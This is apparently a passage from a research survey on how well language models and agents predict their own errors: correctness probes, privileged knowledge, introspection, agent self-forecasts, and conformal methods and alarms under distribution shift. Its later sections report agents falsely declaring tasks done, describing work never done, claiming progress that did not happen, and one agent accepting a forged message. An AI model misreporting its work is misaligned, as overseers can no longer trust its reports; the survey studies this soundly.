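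This pattern suggests that the probe often learned what kind of option is right rather than finding hidden facts. In the stereotype tests, the correct answer to about half the questions is that the text doesn't give enough information. Llama chose that option only 13–27% of the time, while the probe chose it 38–51% of the time. A probe trained on the answer key can learn that this option is often correct. The factual tests better show how many missed facts such a probe can recover, and it recovered very few on them.

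### Predictions from outside the model

A probe can predict a model's errors well without detecting anything private to that model. If a question is obscure, for example, the activations of any model that processes it will reflect that obscurity. Information about a model's errors that only its own internals contain is called *privileged knowledge*. Researchers test for it by comparing predictions made from the model's internals with predictions made by other models.

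In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2026), Xiao, Patil and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict their own and each other's success on MMLU. When the predictor could see the answer, Qwen predicted both models' errors better than Llama did. Qwen answers more MMLU questions correctly (83.5%, against 78.3% for Llama), which helps it spot wrong answers. When the predictor saw only the question, neither model had an advantage in predicting itself. Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%.

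These two percentages are weaker evidence than they look. A predictor that always said "right" would score about 78% on a model that gets about 78% of questions right. An AUROC would be more informative, and the study's other experiments provide some. Xiao and colleagues trained a single 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the graded answers of eight models and called it a generalized correctness model. They compared it with predictors of the same size, each trained only on the model it was to predict:

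| Model whose errors are predicted | Trained on that model only: AUROC | Trained on eight models: AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.857 | 0.890 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.811 | 0.865 |
| Qwen3 8B, the predictor's own base | 0.835 | 0.867 |
| Phi-3-mini, not among the eight | 0.853 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3 32B, not among the eight | 0.876 | 0.877 |

The general predictor predicted Qwen3 8B's errors better than Qwen3 8B itself did after training on its own record. It matched or beat the specialized predictors even on models it had no record of. When Xiao and colleagues used it to decide which of Llama 3 70B's answers to accept, it allowed 30% more coverage than Llama's own probabilities at a 5% error rate among accepted answers.

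They then removed parts of the predictor's input to see where its ability came from. Accuracy fell when they removed the wording of the model's response, and fell again when they removed the option the model had chosen. Removing the model's name lowered the AUROC only slightly, from 0.852 to 0.847. The predictor seems to rely mostly on its own knowledge of the subject and on patterns of difficulty that many models share.

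An operator can get good predictions of a base model's errors without access to its activations. But when the predictor checks answers using its own knowledge, its accuracy doesn't show whether the base model's activations contain additional information about those errors.

### Questions on which models disagree

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Masked by Consensus* that ordinary tests hide privileged knowledge because models tend to fail on the same questions. Suppose two models are both right or both wrong on 800 of 1,000 questions. Someone who knew only the second model's results could predict the first model's with 80% accuracy by assuming the two match. Those predictions would be wrong on all of the other 200 questions, so a difference between inside and outside information should be easiest to find there.

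The researchers trained probes on three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to predict, before a model answered, whether it would succeed. The probes used either that model's own activations or another model's. The models agreed on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. On the full test sets, a model's own activations generally had no reliable advantage over another model's. The researchers then tested the same probes only on questions where the two models had different results.

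On these questions, a model's own activations did better on all three factual sets, closing an average of about 5% of the remaining gap to a perfect AUROC. The gain in AUROC itself was small. In a version of the test that added a 32-billion-parameter model as a rival source of predictions, the three smaller models gained between 0.015 and 0.034. The published figures also imply that probes on those models' own activations had AUROCs of only about 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions when averaged over layers, and about 0.53 to 0.59 with the best layer in each case. Privileged knowledge of factual errors probably exists in these models, but it is too weak to be of much practical use by itself.

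Part of the gap may come from the other model's privileged knowledge. If its activations contain a signal of its own success, a probe trained on all questions will use that signal, because the two models usually succeed on the same questions. On the questions where they differ, the signal predicts the wrong outcome. That would still be evidence that some model's activations contain information about itself.

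Mathematics showed no such advantage. Another model's activations predicted errors as well as the model's own on MATH, and generally better on GSM1K, a set of school math problems. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that difficulty in mathematics depends on the structure of the problem, which any model can process, while success on a factual question depends on what a particular model has memorized. The results by layer fit this explanation. The advantage on factual questions first appeared between a quarter and two-fifths of the way through the network, where earlier studies had found that models retrieve facts. No consistent advantage appeared at any depth for mathematics.

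Much of the signal that models share reflects familiarity with the subject. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns, probes kept 54–75% of their performance above chance on the factual sets and 76% on MATH. On GSM1K they kept none, because nouns such as "savings account" don't indicate how hard the calculation is.

The result for mathematics is compatible with the finding by Lugoloobi and colleagues that probes capture a model's own difficulties. That study compared the model with students, while Ashuach and colleagues compared it with other models. A problem can be hard for language models but easy for people, and another language model's activations will reveal that difficulty as well as the model's own. The small advantage for facts also fits the earlier experiment by Kadavath and colleagues, in which models were only slightly more confident on questions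 that they could answer and another model could not.

### The dispute over introspection

Some researchers call a model's information about itself introspection. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence for it as mixed. In one experiment, a model trained to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations did so better than a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour. In another, models' judgements of whether sentences were grammatical matched their own sentence probabilities no better than another model's. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) similarly reports that similarity between models largely explained an apparent advantage in self-reports. Ashuach and colleagues identified a similar problem for correctness.

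Evidence that models know other things about themselves doesn't necessarily show that they can predict their errors. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its choices help predict its later behaviour more than explanations written by other models do. But a model can accurately describe how it will answer without any information about whether the answer is true. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models can sometimes detect a concept that researchers have inserted into their activations, but acknowledges that models also claim knowledge they lack and deny knowledge they have.

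Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two requirements for introspection. A model's report must depend on something that can't be recovered from the input, and it must come from a representation of the model's own state. They re-examined experiments in which models had learned to predict labels computed from their own activations, and found that simple classifiers given only the input were just as accurate. They also repeated the insertion test on four open models, adding a condition in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept. The models often reported this as tampering with their activations, so they may have detected only that something was unusual.

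By these standards, an accurate probe is not evidence of introspection. Everything a language model does involves activations, even judging whether a film review is positive, which nobody calls introspection. An operator who only wants warnings can ignore the second condition, because an unusual pattern that reliably precedes errors is useful whether or not it represents the model's own state. The first condition still matters in practice, because a signal that can be recovered from the input is available without a probe.

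### Correctness or the model's own judgement

A probe trained to recognize right answers may instead have learned to recognize answers that the model would call right. The two usually coincide, so a high AUROC can't distinguish them. The four possible combinations, with invented numbers for 1,000 answers, are:

| | Model endorses its answer | Model rejects its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | A: 600 | B: 50 |
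| Answer is wrong | C: 100 | D: 250 |

Suppose a probe measures only whether the model would endorse the answer. It gives answers in A and C the same high score, and answers in B and D the same low score. Its AUROC for correctness is still 0.82, because most answers are in A or D. But it ranks every wrong answer in C above every right answer in B, and the answers in C are the confident errors an operator most needs to catch.

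Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tested for this problem using the conflict cases, B and C. A probe that measures correctness should rank B above C, and one that measures self-judgement should do the reverse. Lu used four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and tested them on mathematics problems and questions about film actors. For each question, Lu sampled eight answers and kept one right and one wrong answer if both occurred. Lu then asked the model separately whether it believed each answer was correct. In one example, the model had calculated 14 × 14 as 197 and gave "Yes" a probability of 86%, which puts the answer in C. Lu kept a question only if the probability of "Yes" was at least 70% or at most 30% for each answer. Lu took the activations from the last token of the answer, before the question about belief.

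Lu first tested an ordinary correctness probe, the average activation for right answers minus the average for wrong ones, which used no information about how the model judged its own answers. Lu fitted the probe on one kind of question and applied it to the other. In all eight combinations of model and transfer direction, the probe ranked wrong answers the model had endorsed above right answers it had rejected more often than not. The AUROCs for this reversed order ranged from 0.567 to 0.874.

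Lu then separated the two influences. The self-judgement direction is the average of A − B and C − D, where each letter stands for the average activation in that cell, so correctness stays fixed within each difference. The correctness direction is the average of A − C and B − D, which keeps self-judgement fixed. The two directions add up to A − D, the contrast between answers that are right and endorsed and those that are wrong and rejected. On the conflict cases, the AUROCs were:

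| Where Lu tested the directions | Self-judgement direction, for endorsement | Correctness direction, for correctness |
|---|---|---|
| New questions of the same kind | 0.65–0.92 | 0.22–0.48, with one exception |
| The other kind of question | 0.57–0.93 | 0.17–0.44 |
| MMLU and TruthfulQA | 0.54–0.82 | 0.21–0.49 |

The correctness direction ranked the conflict cases the wrong way round everywhere except for Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics, where it was above chance and about as good as the self-judgement direction. The two directions still differed in all eight transfers between mathematics and films after Lu adjusted for the probability and length of the response.

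The activations may still contain information about correctness despite these low figures. The definitions imply that B − C equals the correctness direction minus the self-judgement direction. If the two directions overlap and self-judgement has the larger effect, an answer in C can score higher than one in B even along the correctness direction. In the conflict cases, the model rejected every correct answer, so a strong self-judgement signal can mask a weak correctness signal. A probe designed to cancel out self-judgement might do better, but Lu did not test one.

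The sample was also highly selected. It included only questions that a model answered both correctly and incorrectly, and only answers on which it gave a firm verdict. The study therefore doesn't show how common conflict cases are in normal use, or whether larger models behave the same way. It also provides little evidence about probes applied before the model answers. Those probes rely mostly on how easy a question is, but the study used one right and one wrong answer to each question, so question difficulty could not affect the difference between the averages for right and wrong answers.

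Orgad and colleagues' results suggest that some probes pick up more than the model's own judgment of its answer. In their tests, the best probes had AUROCs of at least 0.83, while asking the model whether its answer was true gave at most about 0.73. But they trained and tested these probes on the same kind of question, so the probes could also have learned which kinds of answer tend to be wrong in that set. When they tested probes on other kinds of task, most of the advantage over output scores disappeared.

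Confident errors were also the hardest for Orgad and colleagues' probes to identify. They sorted trivia questions by how the model answered over 30 samples, and trained probes to identify each type from one answer. The AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions that drew more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. Tan, Sun and colleagues had more success with self-consistent errors, but their probes only had to separate these errors from correct answers, which is an easier task.

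To check a probe for this weakness before relying on it, a developer can grade a sample of answers, ask the model to judge each one, and compute the probe's AUROC on the conflict cases alone. If that AUROC is well below 0.5, the probe will tend to rate the model's confident errors as correct, even if its overall score is good.

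## Agents predicting success before, during and after a task

An agent has to predict the result of the whole task. Individual steps often have no single correct answer, because several routes can lead to a good result. An agent can take a wrong step and repair it later, or take many sensible steps towards a goal it has misunderstood. But it also gets evidence as it works, such as error messages, search results and test output.

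Even if an agent's confidence in each step is well calibrated, it doesn't determine how likely the whole task is to succeed. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, each step is right 95% of the time, and a single wrong step ruins the result. The agent succeeds in 36% of runs if the errors are independent, in 95% if they all fall in the same 5% of runs, and in none if every run contains exactly one error. A confidence of 95% per step is perfectly calibrated in all three cases. Lin and colleagues make the same point with a different counterexample, and found that errors at different steps were related in real agent runs. In their tests, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

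Models often fail to find the decisive error in a run, even when they know the run failed. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, gave models the records of failed runs and asked which step had caused the failure. Five commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, were right 43–52% of the time on records averaging 9 steps and 25–39% on records averaging 29.

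### Forecasts before starting

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. They warned the models in the prompt that failing after predicting success would be a very serious mistake. They also switched off hidden reasoning, since a model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its prediction.

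Every model overestimated its success rate, though most ranked the tasks better than chance. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to rank tasks better, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. Newer models have since superseded even the latest in the study, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Some more recent models are also overconfident before they start a task. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, and two small models with 9 billion parameters on command-line tasks. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on the easier of two benchmarks and by 15 on the harder one. The small models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points.

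On the easier benchmark, GLM-5.2 had a better Brier score (0.21) than the small models (0.30 and 0.40). But it succeeded in 73% of attempts there, so a constant forecast of 73% would have scored about 0.20 on individual attempts. GLM-5.2's forecasts were therefore probably no more useful than its average success rate.

On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small model Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 solved the task in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. On another task, their forecasts reflected the difference in ability. GLM-5.2 forecast 96% and solved it 29 times, while Qwen3.5-9B forecast 18% and solved it once.

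More reasoning may not help agents predict their own success. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) compares the scores agents predicted for themselves on long, specialized tasks with the scores they got. The agents were overconfident on average, and more reasoning effort had virtually no effect on this, but giving them more information about the task improved their calibration.

### Deciding whether to take a job

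Forecasts matter when failure loses money, as it did in Barkan and colleagues' second experiment. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 if its program worked and lost $1 if it didn't. The model could see the earlier contracts and their outcomes, so it could learn from them.

The researchers drew the contracts from 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. They ran 512 sequences, one for each possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks, so half of the contracts were solvable. A model that accepted every contract would break even, while one that could perfectly tell solvable contracts from unsolvable ones would earn an average of 50 cents per contract.

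Some models learned to make money, notably the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the time, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. Every model failed half of the tasks but still forecast a success rate above 50%.

The successful models improved mainly by accepting fewer contracts, and their ranking of the tasks improved only slightly. The average profit per contract is half the difference between the share of solvable contracts accepted and the share of unsolvable ones accepted. If a model accepts 95% of the solvable contracts and 85% of the unsolvable ones, its average profit is 5 cents. With the same ranking but a stricter threshold, it might accept 65% and 35%, which would raise the average profit to 15 cents.

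Barkan and colleagues also tested whether each model's decisions made sense given its own forecasts. For each level of accumulated profit, they looked for a forecast chance of success above which the model accepted contracts and below which it declined them. These thresholds reproduced nearly all the decisions, and the decisions were consistent with preferring more money to less. The models were roughly rational but acted on inflated forecasts. If a model forecasts a 90% chance of completing a contract when the real chance is 50%, it is right to accept based on that forecast, but it earns nothing on average.

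The models also appeared to avoid risk, since they often declined contracts they had given better than even odds of success. This partly offset their overconfidence. But the results don't establish that the models dislike risk, because a model would make the same choices if it based its decisions on a lower estimate than the percentage it wrote down.

The choice of tasks limits what this experiment can show about self-knowledge. Since the models all solved the same tasks and failed the same tasks, a model could tell the solved tasks from the failed ones by estimating how hard each was for language models in general.

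### Confidence in the middle of a run

More evidence doesn't necessarily improve a forecast. In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten OpenAI and Claude models real software issues to fix from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, and after each call it estimated its chance of eventually fixing the issue.

All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less overconfident. For the Sonnet models, AUROC, which measures how well confidence ranks solved tasks above failed ones, rose at first, then fell below its starting value. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which improved the ranking, but it also rose slowly on tasks they went on to fail. Most of the OpenAI models got better at ranking tasks as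 they progressed. Models that reasoned before each action were no better at ranking tasks than the others, and no less overconfident.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found the opposite trend in confidence. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark on which a solution changes an average of 107 lines across four files. A second agent built on the same model read the record of the work so far and estimated the chance of success. Newer models have superseded these three as well:

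| Model | True success rate | Average forecast at 25% of the run | At 50% | At 75% | AUROC at 25% | At 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 0.62 | 0.52 |

Confidence fell during 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's, but it fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. An operator who stopped runs when confidence dropped would have stopped many that were going to succeed. The drop brought GPT's forecasts closer to its true success rate, reducing its calibration error from 0.32 to 0.19, but its ability to rank successful runs above failed ones stayed close to chance. Gemini's ranking seems to have improved, but it solved only 22 tasks, so the improvement could be noise.

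The different trends may partly reflect which agent made the forecast. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate agent that saw an unfinished attempt. The models and tasks also differed.

A forecast made halfway through a research task can be uninformative. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models as agents that answer hard questions by searching the web. The agents stated their confidence at every step. At the end of a run, this confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither this confidence nor any measure based on token probabilities exceeded 0.60. Even after 90% of the steps, none of these signals reached 0.70, and combining them didn't help.

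The researchers attribute this to agents changing direction. An agent's confidence in a search it will soon abandon is a poor guide to whether its final answer will be correct. On the English-language web-browsing questions, 87% of runs contained at least one explicit change of approach, with an average of 8.5 per run. In one run, the agent was looking for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches, then rose to 95% when it found and checked a man who fitted the clues.

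An operator would therefore do better to act on an agent's confidence at the end of a run than midway. Among runs with confidence below 90% at the halfway point, 64% failed, compared with 62% of all runs. Applied at the end, the same threshold caught 76% of the failures, and 88% of the runs it flagged had failed. Restarting runs that ended with low confidence also produced more correct answers than pausing to reflect during a run, for a similar number of steps.

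Forecasts made partway through were more useful on command-line tasks, where three of the models had halfway AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78. Li and colleagues suggest that an agent that has already changed files is less free to start over, and found that agents changed direction less often on these tasks. This explanation can't hold for all programming, because forecasts on SWE-bench Pro were near chance.

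### Reviewing the finished work

After a task, an agent can inspect what it has produced. Kaddour and colleagues gave a reviewing agent the proposed change to the code, called a patch, and let it read the altered program but not run it. They compared its forecasts with those of an agent that had seen only the task and the original code. They also tried telling the reviewer to look for bugs before giving its estimate:

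| Model | True success rate | Average forecast: before | After | After, looking for bugs | AUROC: before | After | After, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

For all three models, forecasts made before the work ranked the tasks slightly better than ordinary reviews made after it, but none of the differences was statistically significant. For Claude, the 95% confidence intervals were 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and 0.42 to 0.67 after it. Seeing the patch therefore gave no clear benefit.

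One possible explanation is that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. One task involved a new dark-mode setting in a web browser. Before starting, the agent forecast a 45% chance of success, because the solution depended on the exact name of an internal setting that it couldn't look up. After seeing a neat patch, the reviewer raised the forecast to 82%, but the patch failed.

All of these forecasts had worse Brier scores than a constant forecast of each model's actual success rate. The constant forecast would have scored 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude, while the best scores in the table were 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26. An operator who had graded a sample of past tasks would have done better using the average success rate than the agents' percentages.

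Instructing the models to look for bugs reduced overconfidence in all of them. Lowering every forecast equally would also reduce overconfidence, but it wouldn't change how the patches rank. The instruction helps identify bad patches only if it lowers their forecasts more than those for good patches.

GPT's forecasts fell by nearly the same amount on patches that failed (12 percentage points) and patches that worked (11 points). Ordinary rescaling of the original forecasts reduced the calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt, presumably by moving every forecast close to the average success rate.

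For the other two models, the instruction may have helped to identify bad patches. Gemini's forecasts fell by 18 points on failures and 5 on successes, and Claude's by 16 and 8. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix that failed an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer gave it 25%, after finding that another part of the program would still leave out the new field. But the difference between the drops on failures and successes was not statistically significant for either model (*p* = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude), and the bug-finding reviews cost $0.52 each, compared with $0.23 for ordinary ones.

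A bias towards a model's own work doesn't explain the overconfidence. In a test on 25 tasks, GPT gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's patches 51%. Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher, giving them 91% and its own 72%.

Agents from later in 2026 also overrated their finished work. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked agents to rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation, then predict their score on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by an average of 20 percentage points. They often predicted about 80% even when they scored poorly, and their predictions correlated only weakly with their real scores.

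An agent also makes an implicit forecast when it declares a task finished. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) measures how often this declaration is wrong on web tasks that the researchers deliberately made harder. Four of six text-based agents declared completion in at least 99% of runs, and 54–85% of those runs had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 declared completion in only about 65% of runs, but their declarations were not much more reliable, with 55% and 58% of them wrong. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro received a forged message that a product return had succeeded, and finished without checking the order. A final report may also describe work the agent never did, a separate problem that *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Tara Research Team, 2026) measures.

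### Models of late 2026

In *EmbodiedMonitor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models at all three stages. The agents controlled a simulated person in a house, using images and a written list of visible objects. The 100 tasks ranged from waving to jobs with several parts, such as cleaning a stain with a mop and then sitting down. In about half the runs, the simulator caused at least one mishap, such as a dropped object.

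Each agent forecast which of the task's requirements it would meet and gave a confidence that this list was exactly right. An agent that correctly predicts a partial failure therefore counts as correct. In practice, most forecasts said that the agent would meet every requirement. The table shows how well confidence separated right lists from wrong ones:

| Model | AUROC before the task | During | After |
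|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

These values are much higher than those on SWE-bench Pro, but they don't necessarily mean that newer models know their limits better. Tasks that range from waving to long household jobs are easy to rank by likely success, because the long jobs obviously fail more often. The table also leaves out the developers' strongest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

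The models initially predicted almost complete success. They lowered their forecasts during the task, but on average they still overestimated the final result even after finishing. The calibration error of their final assessments ranged from 0.09 to 0.35.

One cause was that the models failed to notice what their actions had done. They often reported progress when nothing relevant had changed, usually because they had acted on the wrong object or had not met the exact requirement. One agent was supposed to eat some bread but dropped it. It concluded from its empty hand that it had eaten the bread, although the bread was visible on the floor. Such mistakes also affected the forecast of the final outcome. When a model changed its forecast along with a false report of progress, its predicted completion rose by an average of 31 percentage points and the forecast's accuracy fell by 27.

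### Which task will fail and which attempt will fail

An agent's predictions can have a high AUROC even if they don't distinguish successful from failed attempts at the same task. Suppose an agent succeeds in nine of ten attempts at task A and one of ten at task B. A predictor that assigns 90% to every attempt at A and 10% to every attempt at B is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.90, but it can't identify which attempt fails at A or which succeeds at B. It is good at *between-task* prediction, which identifies the tasks an agent will tend to fail, but not at *within-task* prediction, which separates successful from failed attempts at the same task. Kaddour and colleagues had one attempt per model at each task, so their AUROCs compare only attempts at different tasks.

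Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, measured the two abilities separately. He trained Qwen2.5 7B, a small and now old model, to state at every step its chance of completing the task, using a calibration reward like that of RLCR but based on the outcome of the whole run. He first trained and tested it on recorded runs from three simulated environments: ALFWorld (household tasks described in text), TextWorld (text adventure games) and WebShop (online shopping). The AUROCs were:

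| Environment | Before training | After training | Step number and output length alone | After training, with those two factors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| TextWorld | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| WebShop | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

Training helped in every environment, but in two of them a formula that ignored the agent's confidence did better. The step number is a strong clue because late steps come mostly from failing runs, as with the clock that rivalled the robot monitors. Some of the agent's improvement remained after Hathidara controlled for step number and output length. The WebShop figures are uncertain because the test data contained only about 20 steps from successful runs.

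Hathidara then trained the agent while it acted in ALFWorld, with six attempts at each task, and looked at the first three steps, where the step number does not help predict success. With four versions of the reward, the overall AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. The between-task AUROC rose from 0.83 to between 0.85 and 0.90, but only one of these increases was statistically significant. The within-task AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 after it, and none of the four versions detectably improved it. The within-task comparisons use only 7 to 13 tasks, because they require tasks at which the agent both succeeded and failed.

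The training method may favour between-task prediction. When all six attempts at a task fail, the reward pushes down the confidence of every attempt, which teaches the agent that the task is hard but not what distinguishes a bad attempt. In TextWorld, within-task prediction improved in the early steps, but only to an AUROC of about 0.51, compared with 0.52 for an agent trained only to write its confidence in the right format.

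Calibration improved far more than either kind of ranking. In ALFWorld, the calibration error over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of this improvement came from the agent learning that success was rare, since its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%.

Between-task prediction is enough for deciding which tasks to give to a person or a stronger model, but stopping a bad attempt early or choosing the best of several results requires within-task prediction. Within-task prediction seems easier once the attempts are complete. Suvarna and colleagues had models score 32 finished attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each command-line task and pick the best one. On the easier benchmark, a random pick succeeded 42% of the time, and a perfect judge would have reached 85%. Qwen3.5-9B's own picks succeeded 54% of the time and GLM-5.2's succeeded 65% of the time.

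## How failure prediction holds up when the data change

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data used to build a system and the data it processes in use, as when a hospital replaces its scanner or a programming team moves from Python to Java. The base model can make more errors after a shift because it was trained on fewer cases like the new ones. The link between confidence and error rate that the operator measured on old cases may also not hold for the new ones.

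When confidence no longer tracks accuracy, errors can rise without any change in coverage or average confidence. Suppose a system answers 800 of 1,000 cases and gets 24 of those answers wrong, a selective risk of 3%. After a shift, it still answers 800 with the same spread of confidence scores, but 30% of the accepted cases are of a new kind that it gets wrong 30% of the time. The 560 familiar cases contribute about 17 errors and the 240 new ones contribute 72, so selective risk rises to about 11%. If confidence had fallen on the new cases, the system would have abstained more often and its selective risk might have stayed near 3%.

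### What conformal methods can guarantee

*Conformal prediction*, a framework that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, can give almost any confidence score a guaranteed error rate. One version limits the share of wrong answers that a system accepts. Suppose an operator has 99 wrong answers from past cases and wants to accept at most 10% of future wrong answers. The operator sorts the 99 confidence scores from lowest to highest and accepts only answers that score above the 90th. If the next wrong answer comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. Only the top ten places are above the threshold, so the system has at most a 10% chance of accepting it.

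This argument requires the old and new cases to be *exchangeable*, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Cards from a well-shuffled deck are exchangeable, and so are patients who arrive at random from an unchanging population. If the hospital replaces its scanner after the 99th case, the next case no longer has an equal chance of taking each place. In the worst case, every wrong answer on the new scanner's images has high confidence, so the system accepts all of them instead of 10%.

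Even when the guarantee holds, it limits only the fraction of the base model's wrong answers that the system accepts. The error rate among accepted answers can still rise if the base model gets worse. Suppose the system accepts 10% of wrong answers and 80% of right ones. If the base model is wrong on 10% of cases, about 1.4% of accepted answers are wrong. If a shift in the data raises the base model's error rate to 50%, that share rises to about 11%, even though the system still accepts only 10% of wrong answers.

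Researchers have found weaker guarantees for data that aren't exchangeable. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) proves that the guarantee weakens only slightly when the data are close to exchangeable. For gradual drift, it suggests giving recent cases more weight. If each case counts 99% as much as the one after it, a case 100 places back counts about 37% as much as the latest.

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) deals with cases where the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input stays the same. If older patients made up 20% of past cases and make up 60% of new ones, the method counts each past case from an older patient three times. This restores the guarantee if the operator knows these ratios or can estimate them accurately from many unlabelled cases. It can't help with a kind of case that is missing from the old data, because there are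 no past examples to weight.

Under *concept shift*, the right answer for the same input changes, for instance when a new guideline reclassifies borderline tumours. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) derives a limit on how much of the guarantee can be lost, and this limit separates the effects of the two kinds of shift. On six data sets, the paper's method reduced the average gap between promised and actual rates to 3.2%.

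For arbitrary, unknown shifts in the data, *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) points to a method by Gibbs and Candès that adjusts itself as the correct answers become known. The method guarantees the chosen error rate only on average over the whole stream of cases. An average error rate of 10% could still mean 50% on a group that makes up one ninth of all cases and 5% on the rest.

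### Alarms for a change in the data

An operator can also monitor the data for shifts. Bar-Shalom and colleagues' method does this without labels. It uses a large set of familiar images to set ten confidence thresholds, each meant to accept a different share of images. For each threshold, it calculates the lowest share that would plausibly be accepted if the data hadn't changed. It then measures the share accepted in a window of recent images and raises an alarm when the shortfalls are statistically significant.

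Researchers tested three networks on ImageNet, adding noise, rotations, attacks and unfamiliar images. For ResNet50, the AUROC for telling shifted windows of images from ordinary ones was 0.78 with 10 images per window, 0.88 with 20 and 0.95 with 50. With 50, it was above 0.90 for all three networks.

This alarm responds only to falling confidence, so it can miss a harmful shift. In the example at the start of this section, coverage stayed at 80% while the error rate rose from 3% to 11%, and the alarm would miss that at any window size. A shift that makes the model more confident can't trigger the alarm either. But a slightly dimmer camera might lower confidence and trigger the alarm without causing any errors.

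Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, track errors directly, using true labels for at least some cases. Their alarm goes off when the average error rate since deployment exceeds the old rate by more than a chosen tolerance, after allowing for chance. The allowance accounts for repeated checking, so constant checking doesn't add false alarms. In the example, 100 graded answers would contain about 11 errors instead of 3. But an average since deployment reacts slowly to a late change. After 10,000 cases at 3%, the average would need another 3,333 cases at 11% to reach 5%.

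Grading a model's answers costs money, and in medicine or lending the right answer may take months to appear. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines a few true labels with many that another model generates, and still guarantees a limit on false alarms.

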